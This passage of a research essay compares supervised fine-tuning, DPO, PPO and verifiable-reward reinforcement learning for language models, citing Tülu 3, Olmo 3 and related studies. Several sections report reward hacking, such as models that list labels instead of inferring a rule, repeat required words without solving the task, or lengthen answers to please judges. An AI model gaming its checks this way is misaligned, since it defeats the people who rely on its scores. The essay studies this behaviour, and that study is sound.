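| LiveCodeBench | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| MMLU | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

DPO did have more data, because it also used the rejected traces. But those traces came from a model that averages 35.1 on the same tests, so they could hardly have been useful demonstrations.

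Ai2's team conjectures that the preferred traces were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. That is possible, but the preferred traces came from Qwen3 32B, which scores higher than the 7B model on all ten tests. They may have suited the 7B model less well than its earlier demonstrations did. Restarting SFT with an unsuitable learning rate can also damage a model, whatever answers it imitates. Training for equally long on more of the original demonstrations would show how much of the 5.8-point loss came from the restart.

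In both experiments, DPO outperformed imitation without sampling any new answers during training. This is evidence that learning from contrasts between answers helps, but it supports reinforcement learning only in a loose sense.

### PPO and DPO on the same preferences

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether full reinforcement learning adds anything to that contrast. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, separately with DPO and PPO on each of five public preference datasets, using at most 60,908 pairs from each. PPO used the same prompts, and its reward model learned from the same pairs, so PPO trained on newly generated answers without any additional preference labels.

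The table gives averages over the five datasets, calculated from the published scores.

| Capability | SFT | After DPO | After PPO | PPO minus DPO | Datasets on which PPO scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 55.4 | 55.4 | 55.3 | −0.1 | 1 of 5 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 48.5 | 49.8 | +1.3 | 3 of 5 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 | +2.9 | 5 of 5 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 62.4 | 59.9 | −2.5 | 1 of 5 |
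| Safety | 91.8 | 87.6 | 89.8 | +2.3 | 2 of 5 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 49.1 | 49.2 | +0.1 | 3 of 5 |
| Overall | 56.8 | 57.7 | 58.4 | +0.7 | 5 of 5 |

The overall difference between PPO and DPO is small but statistically significant. Coding is the only capability on which PPO did better with every dataset. PPO raised the coding average by 1.3 points while DPO lowered it by 1.6, so about half of PPO's advantage in coding comes from DPO's decline.

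PPO's safety advantage over DPO is much less general, because it comes almost entirely from one dataset of conversations rated by volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The volunteers seem to have preferred less cautious answers. Training on their ratings lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, PPO scored 0.2 points lower than DPO on average.

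The gain in reasoning may partly reflect a change in how the models answer. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to write out their working on math and reasoning problems, even when the prompt contained no worked examples.

The choice of data affected the scores much more than the choice of algorithm. With DPO, the overall average ranged from 54.7 on the Chatbot Arena data to 61.0 on UltraFeedback, a difference of 6.3 points. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data never changed the average by more than 1.2 points.

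A reward model can add knowledge that is not in its training labels. When the researchers replaced the 13B reward model with a 70B one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, the PPO model's GSM8K score rose from 53.0 to 58.0, though its average over all tests rose by only 0.6 points. Since the labels were the same, the GSM8K gain presumably came from what the larger model had learned before it was trained on them.

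PPO can also learn from prompts without labelled answers, which DPO cannot do. Using PPO with prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70B reward model, Ivison and colleagues raised the GSM8K score from 46 per cent after SFT to 62 per cent. A comparison on identical data leaves out this advantage, so it is a good test of the algorithms but can understate what PPO offers a developer with plenty of unlabelled prompts.

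Ai2 got a different ranking a few months later, while developing Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues compared algorithms on UltraFeedback, starting from an early SFT model that averaged 55.7. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2 in the one setting they report, and PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5 with two settings. Length-normalised DPO ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 over six settings and was the only method to improve on the SFT model.

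DPO's 1.8-point lead over PPO is weak evidence that it is the better method, because it compares the best of six length-normalised DPO runs with the better of only two PPO runs. The median of the six DPO scores is about 55.5, the same as PPO's better run. The top DPO score of 57.3 came from one pass through the data. With the same learning rate and β, three passes gave only 53.4, and anyone who had tried just that setting would have concluded that length-normalised DPO was worse than PPO.

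Later in development, Lambert and colleagues compared PPO with DPO more carefully. They trained a reward model on one of their preference mixtures and ran PPO on the same prompts, with several values of β and two warm-up schedules for the learning rate. The best PPO runs scored slightly below DPO's average. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO took about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as many machine-hours.

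This comparison probably favored DPO a little. The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, but had run most of their preference experiments with DPO and used the results to choose their data. In the two Ai2 projects, the algorithms differed by about a point on a broad average, in one direction or the other. The preference data and the training settings each had a larger effect, so a developer with a limited budget has good reason to choose DPO.

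### Learning from wrong answers

The failure of SFT on preferred answers suggests that rejected answers carry useful information, and the mathematics of DPO shows how a model could use it. SFT on the preferred answer y⁺ moves the model's weights in the direction that makes y⁺ more probable, written ∇ log π(y⁺ | x). For one pair, DPO moves them in the direction

β · w · [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

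where w is close to 1 when the model's implied rewards rank the pair wrongly and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. DPO therefore spends most of its effort on pairs that the model still gets wrong.

The subtraction also removes what the two answers share. "Twelve pens cost £8" and "Twelve pens cost £24" begin with the same three words in the same context, so those words cancel and only the price affects the update. SFT on the first answer would also train the model on "Twelve pens cost", which it may already write well. Long traces from two different models rarely share exact wording, but Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B probably share many habits of style. If those habits partly cancel, DPO could teach the 7B Olmo model to reason more like Qwen3 32B without making it copy Qwen's style, whereas SFT on the same traces would make it copy that style.

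Showing a model the rejected answers is not enough by itself. Dubois and colleagues also fine-tuned on both answers in each pair, each preceded by a marker showing whether the labeler had preferred it, and used the "preferred" marker at test time. In simulation this scored 32.4, the lowest of the methods they trained on the comparisons and 4.3 points below the starting model. DPO differs in that its loss lowers the probability of the rejected answer.

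This explanation fits *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, in which training Tülu on pairs written by much smaller models still improved it. The explanation does not show why PPO should ever beat DPO, since both learn from rejected answers.

### Training on the model's own answers

Unlike DPO, PPO keeps training on the model's current answers. Tülu 3's data trials had already suggested that on-policy answers help. Ivison and colleagues report that Xu and others found that DPO does badly when the preference data differs from the starting model's own answers, and that PPO and a partly online version of DPO do better, notably on code.

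Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, isolated the effect of new samples more strictly by using the same optimiser throughout. They trained models from Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarise Reddit posts. For the offline version, they ran DPO on human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same SFT checkpoint, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current model, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both versions used the same hyperparameters and number of training steps.

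Online DPO beat offline DPO by about 10 to 12 points of win rate, whether training used all the comparisons or only a small fraction. GPT-4o was the judge, and the experiments used three random seeds. A round of online DPO also improved a model already trained with offline DPO on the same comparisons, without any new human labels.

In theory, this gap should not exist, since a DPO model also implies a reward for every answer. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the separate reward model can express the same rewards as the DPO model, and training always finds the best solution, then training a reward model first and optimizing a policy against it produces the same policy as DPO. The new samples also add no information about what people like, because the reward model that scores them learned only from the original comparisons.

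The researchers tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples did not simply make optimisation easier. If reward models were just better at learning from varied data, the advantage should have disappeared when comparisons came only from the SFT model's own answers. With those comparisons, online DPO from the SFT model did no better than offline DPO, but running it after offline DPO still improved the model.

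They did find that ordinary reward models predict human choices better than DPO models do, even with the same starting checkpoint and data, and are better at picking the best of n summaries. They suggest this is because judging a summary is a simpler skill than writing one, and a network can learn a simpler skill from fewer examples. Reward model training finds a fairly simple rule for judging, so the online stage needs to consider only models that do well under such a rule. DPO has to learn how to write directly from the comparisons.

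This account predicts that online training loses its advantage when judging is as hard as writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction in two ways. They first asked for two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge, and online training added at most about 1 point. They then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. A reward model would in effect have to have learned the reference to predict that score, and a model that had learned the reference could write it out. Online training did not improve the scores, but another pass of offline DPO improved them slightly, so they had not reached their limit.

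Both results fit the theory, but they also have other possible explanations. 25 samples of a two-word summary can vary only a little, so the best and worst may hardly differ. With ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the reference may be inaccurate, and optimising against an inaccurate reward shouldn't help under any theory. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

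The account may also apply less well outside summarisation. The researchers argue that judging summaries is simple because a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries about as well as one of the same size as the policy. But in experiments by Ivison and colleagues, using a larger reward model to choose among 16 answers raised the SFT model's average on a broad set of tests by 10.3 points, against 5.8 with a smaller one. Judging answers across many subjects, including mathematics, evidently takes more knowledge than judging a summary of a Reddit post.

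When a problem has a known final answer, a program can easily check a model's response against it. Under the theory, RLVR should therefore have a strong advantage on these problems. But the stored answers are also new information, so a fair SFT baseline should have access to them too.

### Whether better demonstrations would close the gap

The best argument against crediting reinforcement learning accepts all these results and questions the baseline, because what SFT can teach depends on the source of its demonstrations. Li and Liu show that SFT performs the same kind of reweighting as KL-penalised reinforcement learning, with a reward implied by the demonstrations. Write p(y | x) for the distribution that the demonstrations come from. Up to a constant for each prompt, the implied reward is

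r(x, y) = β · log [ p(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The formula also works in the other direction. Given any reward, a developer could in principle sample demonstrations in proportion to π₀ · exp(r / β), and SFT on enough of them would give the same model that PPO is meant to produce. On this view, neither method can lead to a better model than the other, and if SFT does worse in an experiment, it was trained on the wrong demonstrations.

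If the starting model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, a developer needs to draw 100 samples from it, on average, to get one correct demonstration. Reinforcement learning needs as many at first, but once the model solves the problem half the time, it needs only two for each correct answer. Rejection sampling in several rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2, reduces the number of samples in much the same way, but trains with the SFT loss. The remaining differences are that reinforcement learning updates the model more often and also learns from the model's failed attempts.

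Some results support the argument. OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, trained with SFT alone, beat Nvidia's finished AceReason model on one of two AIME exams. The rough estimate for WebGPT suggested that spending the same labelling time on demonstrations would have produced much of PPO's gain. That estimate is the closest result here to a test with equal labelling budgets, because Dubois and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues, and Swamy and colleagues all held the preference comparisons fixed and did not give SFT equal labelling time.

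More demonstrations of the same kind are unlikely to be enough. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 52,000 added 2.5 points in simulation but slightly lowered the score from human judges. PPO added about 10 points on both measures, using comparisons on 10,000 instructions and some unlabelled prompts. The argument therefore depends on better demonstrations, and a stronger teacher does not guarantee them, since training on Qwen3 32B traces made Olmo 3 worse.

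The *Olmo 3* control still falls short of the baseline that Li and Liu want. Ai2 filtered the preferred traces by topic and for references to the model's identity, but not for correct final answers, so SFT also trained the model to imitate Qwen's mistakes. Acikgoz and colleagues came closer in 2026. They fine-tuned their teacher on its own correct answers, and this helped it far less than RLVR did. Because the demonstrations were correct and in the model's own style, neither poor quality nor an unfamiliar teacher explains the difference.

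Even so, a model's own correct answers come mostly from problems it can already solve, unless the developer collects more from the hard ones. A stricter test would give SFT as many samples as RLVR uses, keep an equal number of correct answers per problem, and collect a new set from the improved model after every round.

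## Checking that a gain is real and general

Experiments that hold the data fixed help show which method produced a gain, but they don't show whether the gain is real or extends beyond the test that measured it. The score may have risen because the judge prefers longer answers, because the training data resembles the test, or because the test problems appeared in the pretraining data. Even a real gain is ambiguous, because a model can score higher by solving new problems or by more often solving problems it could already solve.

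### Length and the judge's taste

PPO usually makes answers longer, and both people and language-model judges tend to prefer long answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's gain came from length. They trained 7B LLaMA models on three preference datasets: human comparisons from WebGPT, votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and conversations with machine-made preferences from RLCD. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

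The researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each group. Suppose, for example, that short answers earn a reward of 1.0 and long ones 2.0, and the SFT model writes equal numbers of each, for an average of 1.5. After PPO, 90 per cent of the answers are long, and answers of each length score 0.1 higher than before, which raises the average to 2.0. Only 0.1 of the 0.5-point gain, or 20 per cent, came from higher rewards for answers of the same length.

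In the real experiments this share was 2 per cent on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is shaky, because the answers before and after PPO hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the WebGPT share was 15 per cent. On Stack Exchange the SFT answers were already close to the length limit, so PPO had little room to lengthen them.

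Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a rule that ignores what the answer says:

length-only reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

With a target of 120 tokens, any 90-token answer earns 0.75. The table gives win rates over the SFT model on 500 prompts, as judged by language models imitating human labelers.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
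| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The last row suggests that the judges were not simply preferring longer answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer answers than length-only PPO, yet they did much worse, so length-only PPO must have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty kept the answers sensible, so the model had to lengthen them by adding description. Without the penalty, the win rates on these two datasets fell to 53 and 51 per cent.

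The experiment is stronger evidence against the reward models, which had learned from tens of thousands of comparisons but did no better than a rule that counts tokens. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 per cent to 52.6, close to chance. Much of the extra length was also unnecessary. Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT cut the average answer to 128 tokens, and the shorter answers still won 49 per cent of comparisons with those from standard PPO.

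These were small models trained on public data, so one can't assume that length accounts for as much of the gain in every RLHF result. In the summarisation experiments by Stiennon and colleagues, length explained only about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT. A longer answer may also be better because it contains more of what the user needs.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to remove the bias from the win rate itself. They fitted a logistic model to the judge's choices:

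log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term measures how good the tested model is relative to the baseline. The length term depends on how much longer its answer is, with diminishing effect as the difference grows. The instruction term allows for requests that the baseline handles unusually well or badly. To correct the win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all requests. If the model term for a request is −0.5, the length term 0.8 and the instruction term 0, the predicted chance of winning is 57 per cent, but at equal length it would be 38 per cent.

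To test the correction for length, the researchers told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent before correction and from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent after it. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena's voters, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places in the ranking, which suggests that some of them had been winning because their answers were longer.

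The correction for length is incomplete. An older version of GPT-4 still scored between 21.6 and 33.8 per cent depending on how much detail the prompt requested, nearly as wide a range as before the correction. Some of that variation may be fair, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. The correction also doesn't address other biases, such as a preference for lists, so these could still affect Tülu 3's AlpacaEval scores, which already include the correction.

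### Tests that the developers did not train towards

Developers who run the same benchmarks hundreds of times tend to choose data and settings that suit those benchmarks. Lambert and colleagues held back some tests while developing Tülu 3, and these show how far its gains carried over. The table gives the scores on these unseen tests, with the development test of the same skill in brackets. AGIEval contains questions from exams such as the SAT, and the hard part of BigCodeBench contains 148 programming tasks.

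| Unseen test (development test) | 8B SFT | 8B DPO | 8B RLVR | 70B SFT | 70B DPO | 70B RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (MMLU) | 31.9 | 31.2 | 35.7 | 43.3 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| AGIEval (BIG-Bench Hard) | 56.2 | 61.8 | 59.3 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (MATH) | 32.3 | 33.0 | 35.4 | 49.7 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| BigCodeBench (HumanEval) | 11.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 23.0 | 21.6 |
| IFEval-OOD (IFEval) | 17.6 | 23.9 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 26.4 | 27.8 |
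| Average, unseen tests | 29.9 | 31.9 | 32.4 | 41.0 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Average, matching development tests | 64.9 | 68.3 | 68.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 |

On average, DPO's gain carried over to the unseen tests. At 8B, it added 3.4 points on the development tests and 2.0 on the unseen ones. At 70B, it added 2.4 points on the development tests and 3.4 on the unseen ones, though most of the unseen gain came from BigCodeBench, where the model solved 34 problems instead of 18. Scores on the other four unseen tests rose by about 1.5 points on average.

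Lambert and colleagues conclude that the later stages improved performance on the harder unseen tests of reasoning and coding. The 70B model did improve on coding, but the number of coding problems the 8B model solved fell from 17 to 14 and then to 11. With so few problems, that decline could be due to chance.

The gain in mathematics carried over worst. At 8B, DPO improved results greatly on MATH but only slightly on DeepMind Mathematics, and at 70B its gain on MATH did not carry over to DeepMind Mathematics at all. LaTeX formatting explains part of the difference, but MATH results alone would still greatly overstate how much DPO improved mathematics in general.

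Instruction following carried over to new constraints better than one might expect from the low scores. IFEval-OOD has 52 types of constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. At 8B, DPO added 8.3 points on IFEval and 6.3 on IFEval-OOD. The finished model still scored only 24.3 on IFEval-OOD, compared with 82.4 on IFEval. Lambert and colleagues found such gaps in every model they tested and take them as a sign of overfitting to IFEval. But the new constraints may just be harder. For example, one requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

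An experiment on the SFT data is better evidence of overfitting. When the team left out the synthetic demonstrations based on imaginary people, some of which targeted precise instructions, IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while IFEval-OOD barely changed, from 17.6 to 18.0. These demonstrations had taught the model IFEval's own types of constraint and little about constraints in general. By contrast, leaving out the mathematics demonstrations lowered MATH by 8.0 points and DeepMind Mathematics by 9.0.

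*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint and is one of the tests in the Olmo 3 results. The 8B Tülu 3 model scored 20.7 on IFBench after SFT, 25.5 after DPO and 28.9 after RLVR. The gain from RLVR amounts to about ten more prompts, which is consistent with the small change on IFEval-OOD.

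RLVR raised scores much more when the training was broader. Pyatkin and colleagues trained the DPO checkpoint with GRPO on IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6. Putting several constraints in one prompt and varying the numbers in them both helped. The model did worse, even on types of constraint it had trained on, when the training limits did not overlap with those in the test, for example 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20.

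The training that produced this improvement also lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 21.3 and its MMLU score by 2.3 points. The researchers also used GPT-4.1 to rate how well the answers dealt with each request apart from its constraints, and the answers from before RLVR scored higher. One prompt posed a problem about a flower shop's profits and required certain words in the answer. The trained model repeated those words in bold, over and over, without solving the problem.

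Adding a reward model's score to the checked reward restored AlpacaEval to 31.6, but IFBench then reached only 30, so most of the gain on new constraints disappeared. That run may also have differed in other ways, such as length and batch size, so the added score may not account for all of the change. Still, the result suggests that the first model may have learned partly to put constraints ahead of the user's request, which would help on any constraint, new or old.

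Pyatkin and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO on the same prompts and constraints, using the same checking programs to choose the DPO pairs.

| Start and method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| From SFT, with DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| From SFT, with GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| From DPO, with more DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| From DPO, with GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO in every comparison, and the researchers recommend it. But its lead of about 9 or 10 points on IFEval shrank to 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench, a difference of about ten prompts and four prompts, respectively. The evidence that reinforcement learning is better than DPO is therefore weak for constraints that were not used in training.

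A rising reward during training is even weaker evidence, since the checking program can be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one, by Zhang and others, incomplete unit tests accepted some incorrect programs, which inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but had practically no effect on accuracy on held-out tests. Checkers can also be too strict. An audit of widely used mathematics checkers found that four configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 per cent of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. A stage that only changes how a model writes its answers can therefore raise or lower its score.

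### Random rewards and contaminated tests

A placebo test for RLVR is to train a model with rewards that contain no information about whether an answer is right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model that many researchers use for RLVR experiments. Before this training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The table shows how many points it gained from GRPO with different rewards.

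| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

On this model, only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained depend on the reward being better than random. Someone who ran only the normal version would have attributed the whole gain to the checked answers.

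The effect depended strongly on the model. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The 7B OLMo 2 base model and its SFT version improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. This supports the earlier results in which RLVR raised OLMo 2's mathematics scores, although those runs started from DPO checkpoints and used different training problems.

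Contamination is an obvious possible explanation. If Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems and their solutions, almost any further training might help the model recall the answers. The AIME results are consistent with this. On the 2024 exam, coin-toss rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. The 2025 exam was written after the models' training data ended. On that exam, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and argues that contamination makes such results unreliable.

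The same paper also found that Qwen's base models did much worse when the prompt used Qwen's official chat format, which they had not yet learned to handle. The starting score in such an experiment can therefore be too low, in which case part of the later gain comes only from the model adjusting to the format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, gained very little from RLVR with any of these rewards.

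Shao and colleagues prefer an explanation based on habits from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code in its working, although it cannot run the code. It did so in 65 per cent of its answers before reinforcement learning and in more than 90 per cent afterwards, even with spurious rewards. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it.

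More frequent use of code can account for only part of the gain. With 65 per cent of answers using code, the accuracies with and without code average to 49.4 per cent, which is the starting score. If every answer used code and the accuracies stayed the same, the score would rise to 60.9 per cent, a gain of 11.5 points, but the coin toss produced a gain of 21.4 points. Either the answers with code also became more accurate, or something else contributed.

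Random rewards should push each answer up as often as down, so it is odd that they can strengthen any habit. In a revision from February 2026, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which limits how far an update is rewarded for moving a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.02 reaches it on rising to 0.024, but a token with probability 0.9 can never reach it, because its probability would have to rise to 1.08, above the maximum of 1. Over many random updates, this asymmetry can favor whatever the model already tends to write.

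Other researchers disagree about how much each explanation matters. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change the model's entropy, and that the problems it used for reinforcement learning do not appear among the published sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data. Qwen could still have seen the test problems somewhere on the web.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that Qwen is not the only model affected. In its experiments, an OLMo 2 checkpoint was trained with random rewards on "questions" made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and a Qwen and a Llama model showed the same pattern. Random tokens contain no test problem to rehearse, so the instruction alone seems able to bring out behaviour the model already has. As of October 2026,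 Gupta and Joshi still treat the cause of these gains as unsettled.

Whatever the cause, *Spurious Rewards* is right to recommend testing a new reward on several model families. Adding a random-reward control on the same model, and a test written after that model's pretraining ended, would further strengthen the evidence for a gain.

### New ability or better odds

Suppose a gain survives all these checks. It may still consist of problems that the earlier checkpoint could solve on a lucky attempt. Pass@k, which Tülu 3 used with ten attempts for code, helps to tell the difference. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

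chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems in the test.

On an invented test of 100 problems, the starting model solves 50 in half its attempts at each, another 30 in one attempt out of 20, and the last 20 never. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 50 in 95 per cent of attempts and 10 of the next 30 in half of its attempts. It never solves the other 40.

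| Attempts per problem (k) | Starting model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5% | 52.5% |
| 8 | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 79.8% | 60.0% |

With one attempt, the trained model scores twice as high as the starting model. With eight attempts they are level, and with 100 the starting model is well ahead, because training has made 20 difficult problems practically impossible for the trained model. Most users want one answer and would choose the trained model, but its higher score with one attempt doesn't show that it can solve anything new.

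According to Hu and colleagues, Yue and others found in 2025 that RLVR raised pass@1, but the base model caught up on pass@k at large k. Yue and others concluded that RLVR concentrates the model on solutions it could already reach and does not extend its reasoning. This conclusion fits the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective.

At large k, however, a base model can earn credit for a correct answer reached through faulty working. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63 per cent chance of including the right one. Checking the working of the successful attempts would show how often it is faulty.

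ProRL (2025), in which Nvidia researchers ran reinforcement learning for much longer than was usual, is the best-known result suggesting that this training can add solutions the base model lacked. Hu and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liu and others in which models produced solutions after reinforcement learning that were absent from the base model. Such absence is hard to prove, because a base model that fails a problem 1,000 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as about 0.3 per cent. A long training run samples far more than 1,000 answers in total and could find and reinforce such a solution.

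A language model gives almost every string some probability, so the base model could in principle have written almost any solution. Li and Liu therefore consider what a model can produce within a stated budget of attempts, which they call its accessible support. They distinguish solutions that are rare but turn up with repeated sampling from solutions behind a "barrier", a series of unlikely steps that sampling almost never gets through. Reinforcement learning elicits a capability if it makes the first kind common, whereas a training pipeline creates one if it gets through the barrier, perhaps with the help of search or tools.

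Whether reinforcement learning adds new ability or only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce depends partly on k, the number of samples drawn per problem. A result that counts as new ability at k = 10 may count as better odds at k = 10,000. Both sides should therefore state k, and a claim of new ability should still hold when k is increased.

By 2026 the two findings look less contradictory. Hu and colleagues point to work by Yuan, Cheng and others on artificial reasoning tasks, where reinforcement learning could combine skills to solve unfamiliar problems if SFT had taught the basic skills separately, but generalised as poorly as in the earlier studies if SFT had used complete reasoning traces. Qu's experiments on small models likewise suggest that reinforcement learning can assemble skills once the model sometimes samples a complete solution. These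 are controlled tasks, and nobody has established how often the same thing happens in a full-sized pipeline. The stage results for Tülu 3 are not enough to tell, since they include pass@10 only for code and give single-attempt scores for mathematics.

### Variety and the dispute over generalisation

A model that concentrates on its best answers will give less varied ones. In 2023 Kirk and others compared SFT with RLHF on summarisation and instruction following in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. The RLHF models did better on inputs unlike the training data, and their advantage grew as the inputs differed more. But their answers to a given prompt were much less varied than those of the SFT models.

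Whether the loss of variety matters depends on the use. Users rarely need 25 different answers to a question like the pen prompt, and Llama 2's answers to factual questions became more uniform after RLHF while its poems stayed varied. Uniform answers are a drawback for brainstorming and for any method that samples many answers and picks the best. Lost variety can also hurt accuracy. Hu and colleagues cite Nguyen and others, who found that when reinforcement learning narrows a model's reasoning, the model does worse on questions outside the training distribution.

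That finding is in tension with the title of a 2025 paper by Chu and others, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which is the most quoted claim in this area. In one of their tasks, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king each counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved the model's score under the new rule, while SFT lowered it. The researchers still needed some SFT first so that the model would give answers in a form they could check.

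Later work suggests that the amount and kind of SFT matter a great deal. According to Hu and colleagues, Jin and others found that if SFT has badly overfitted a model, reinforcement learning cannot fully restore its performance on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues found that repeated passes over the same demonstrations could raise the SFT score without improving the final model. Both results concern too much SFT on too little data, so they support a narrower criticism than the claim that SFT memorises.

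In the Tülu 3 data experiments, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gave the same model a general gain in mathematics but a narrow one in following precise instructions. The mathematics demonstrations helped as much on an unseen test as on the one the developers used. The demonstrations of following precise instructions helped only on IFEval, the test used during development. The loss function was the same, so the difference must lie in the data or the skill. One possibility is that the mathematics data covered many kinds of problem, while the instruction data covered a short list of constraints that the model could learn one by one.

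Models can also learn narrow tricks from reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models are supposed to work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only the labels they predict. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels instead, in one case on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks, which left them with no rule to apply to new examples. Pyatkin and colleagues found that RLVR carried over to new constraints much better when the training constraints were more varied.

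A fair comparison would therefore give both methods equally varied training problems and then test them under new rules. In the card game, for instance, the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning problems could both use several values for the face cards, and the test could use values that appeared in neither. If SFT still failed, the training method would explain the failure much better than the data would.
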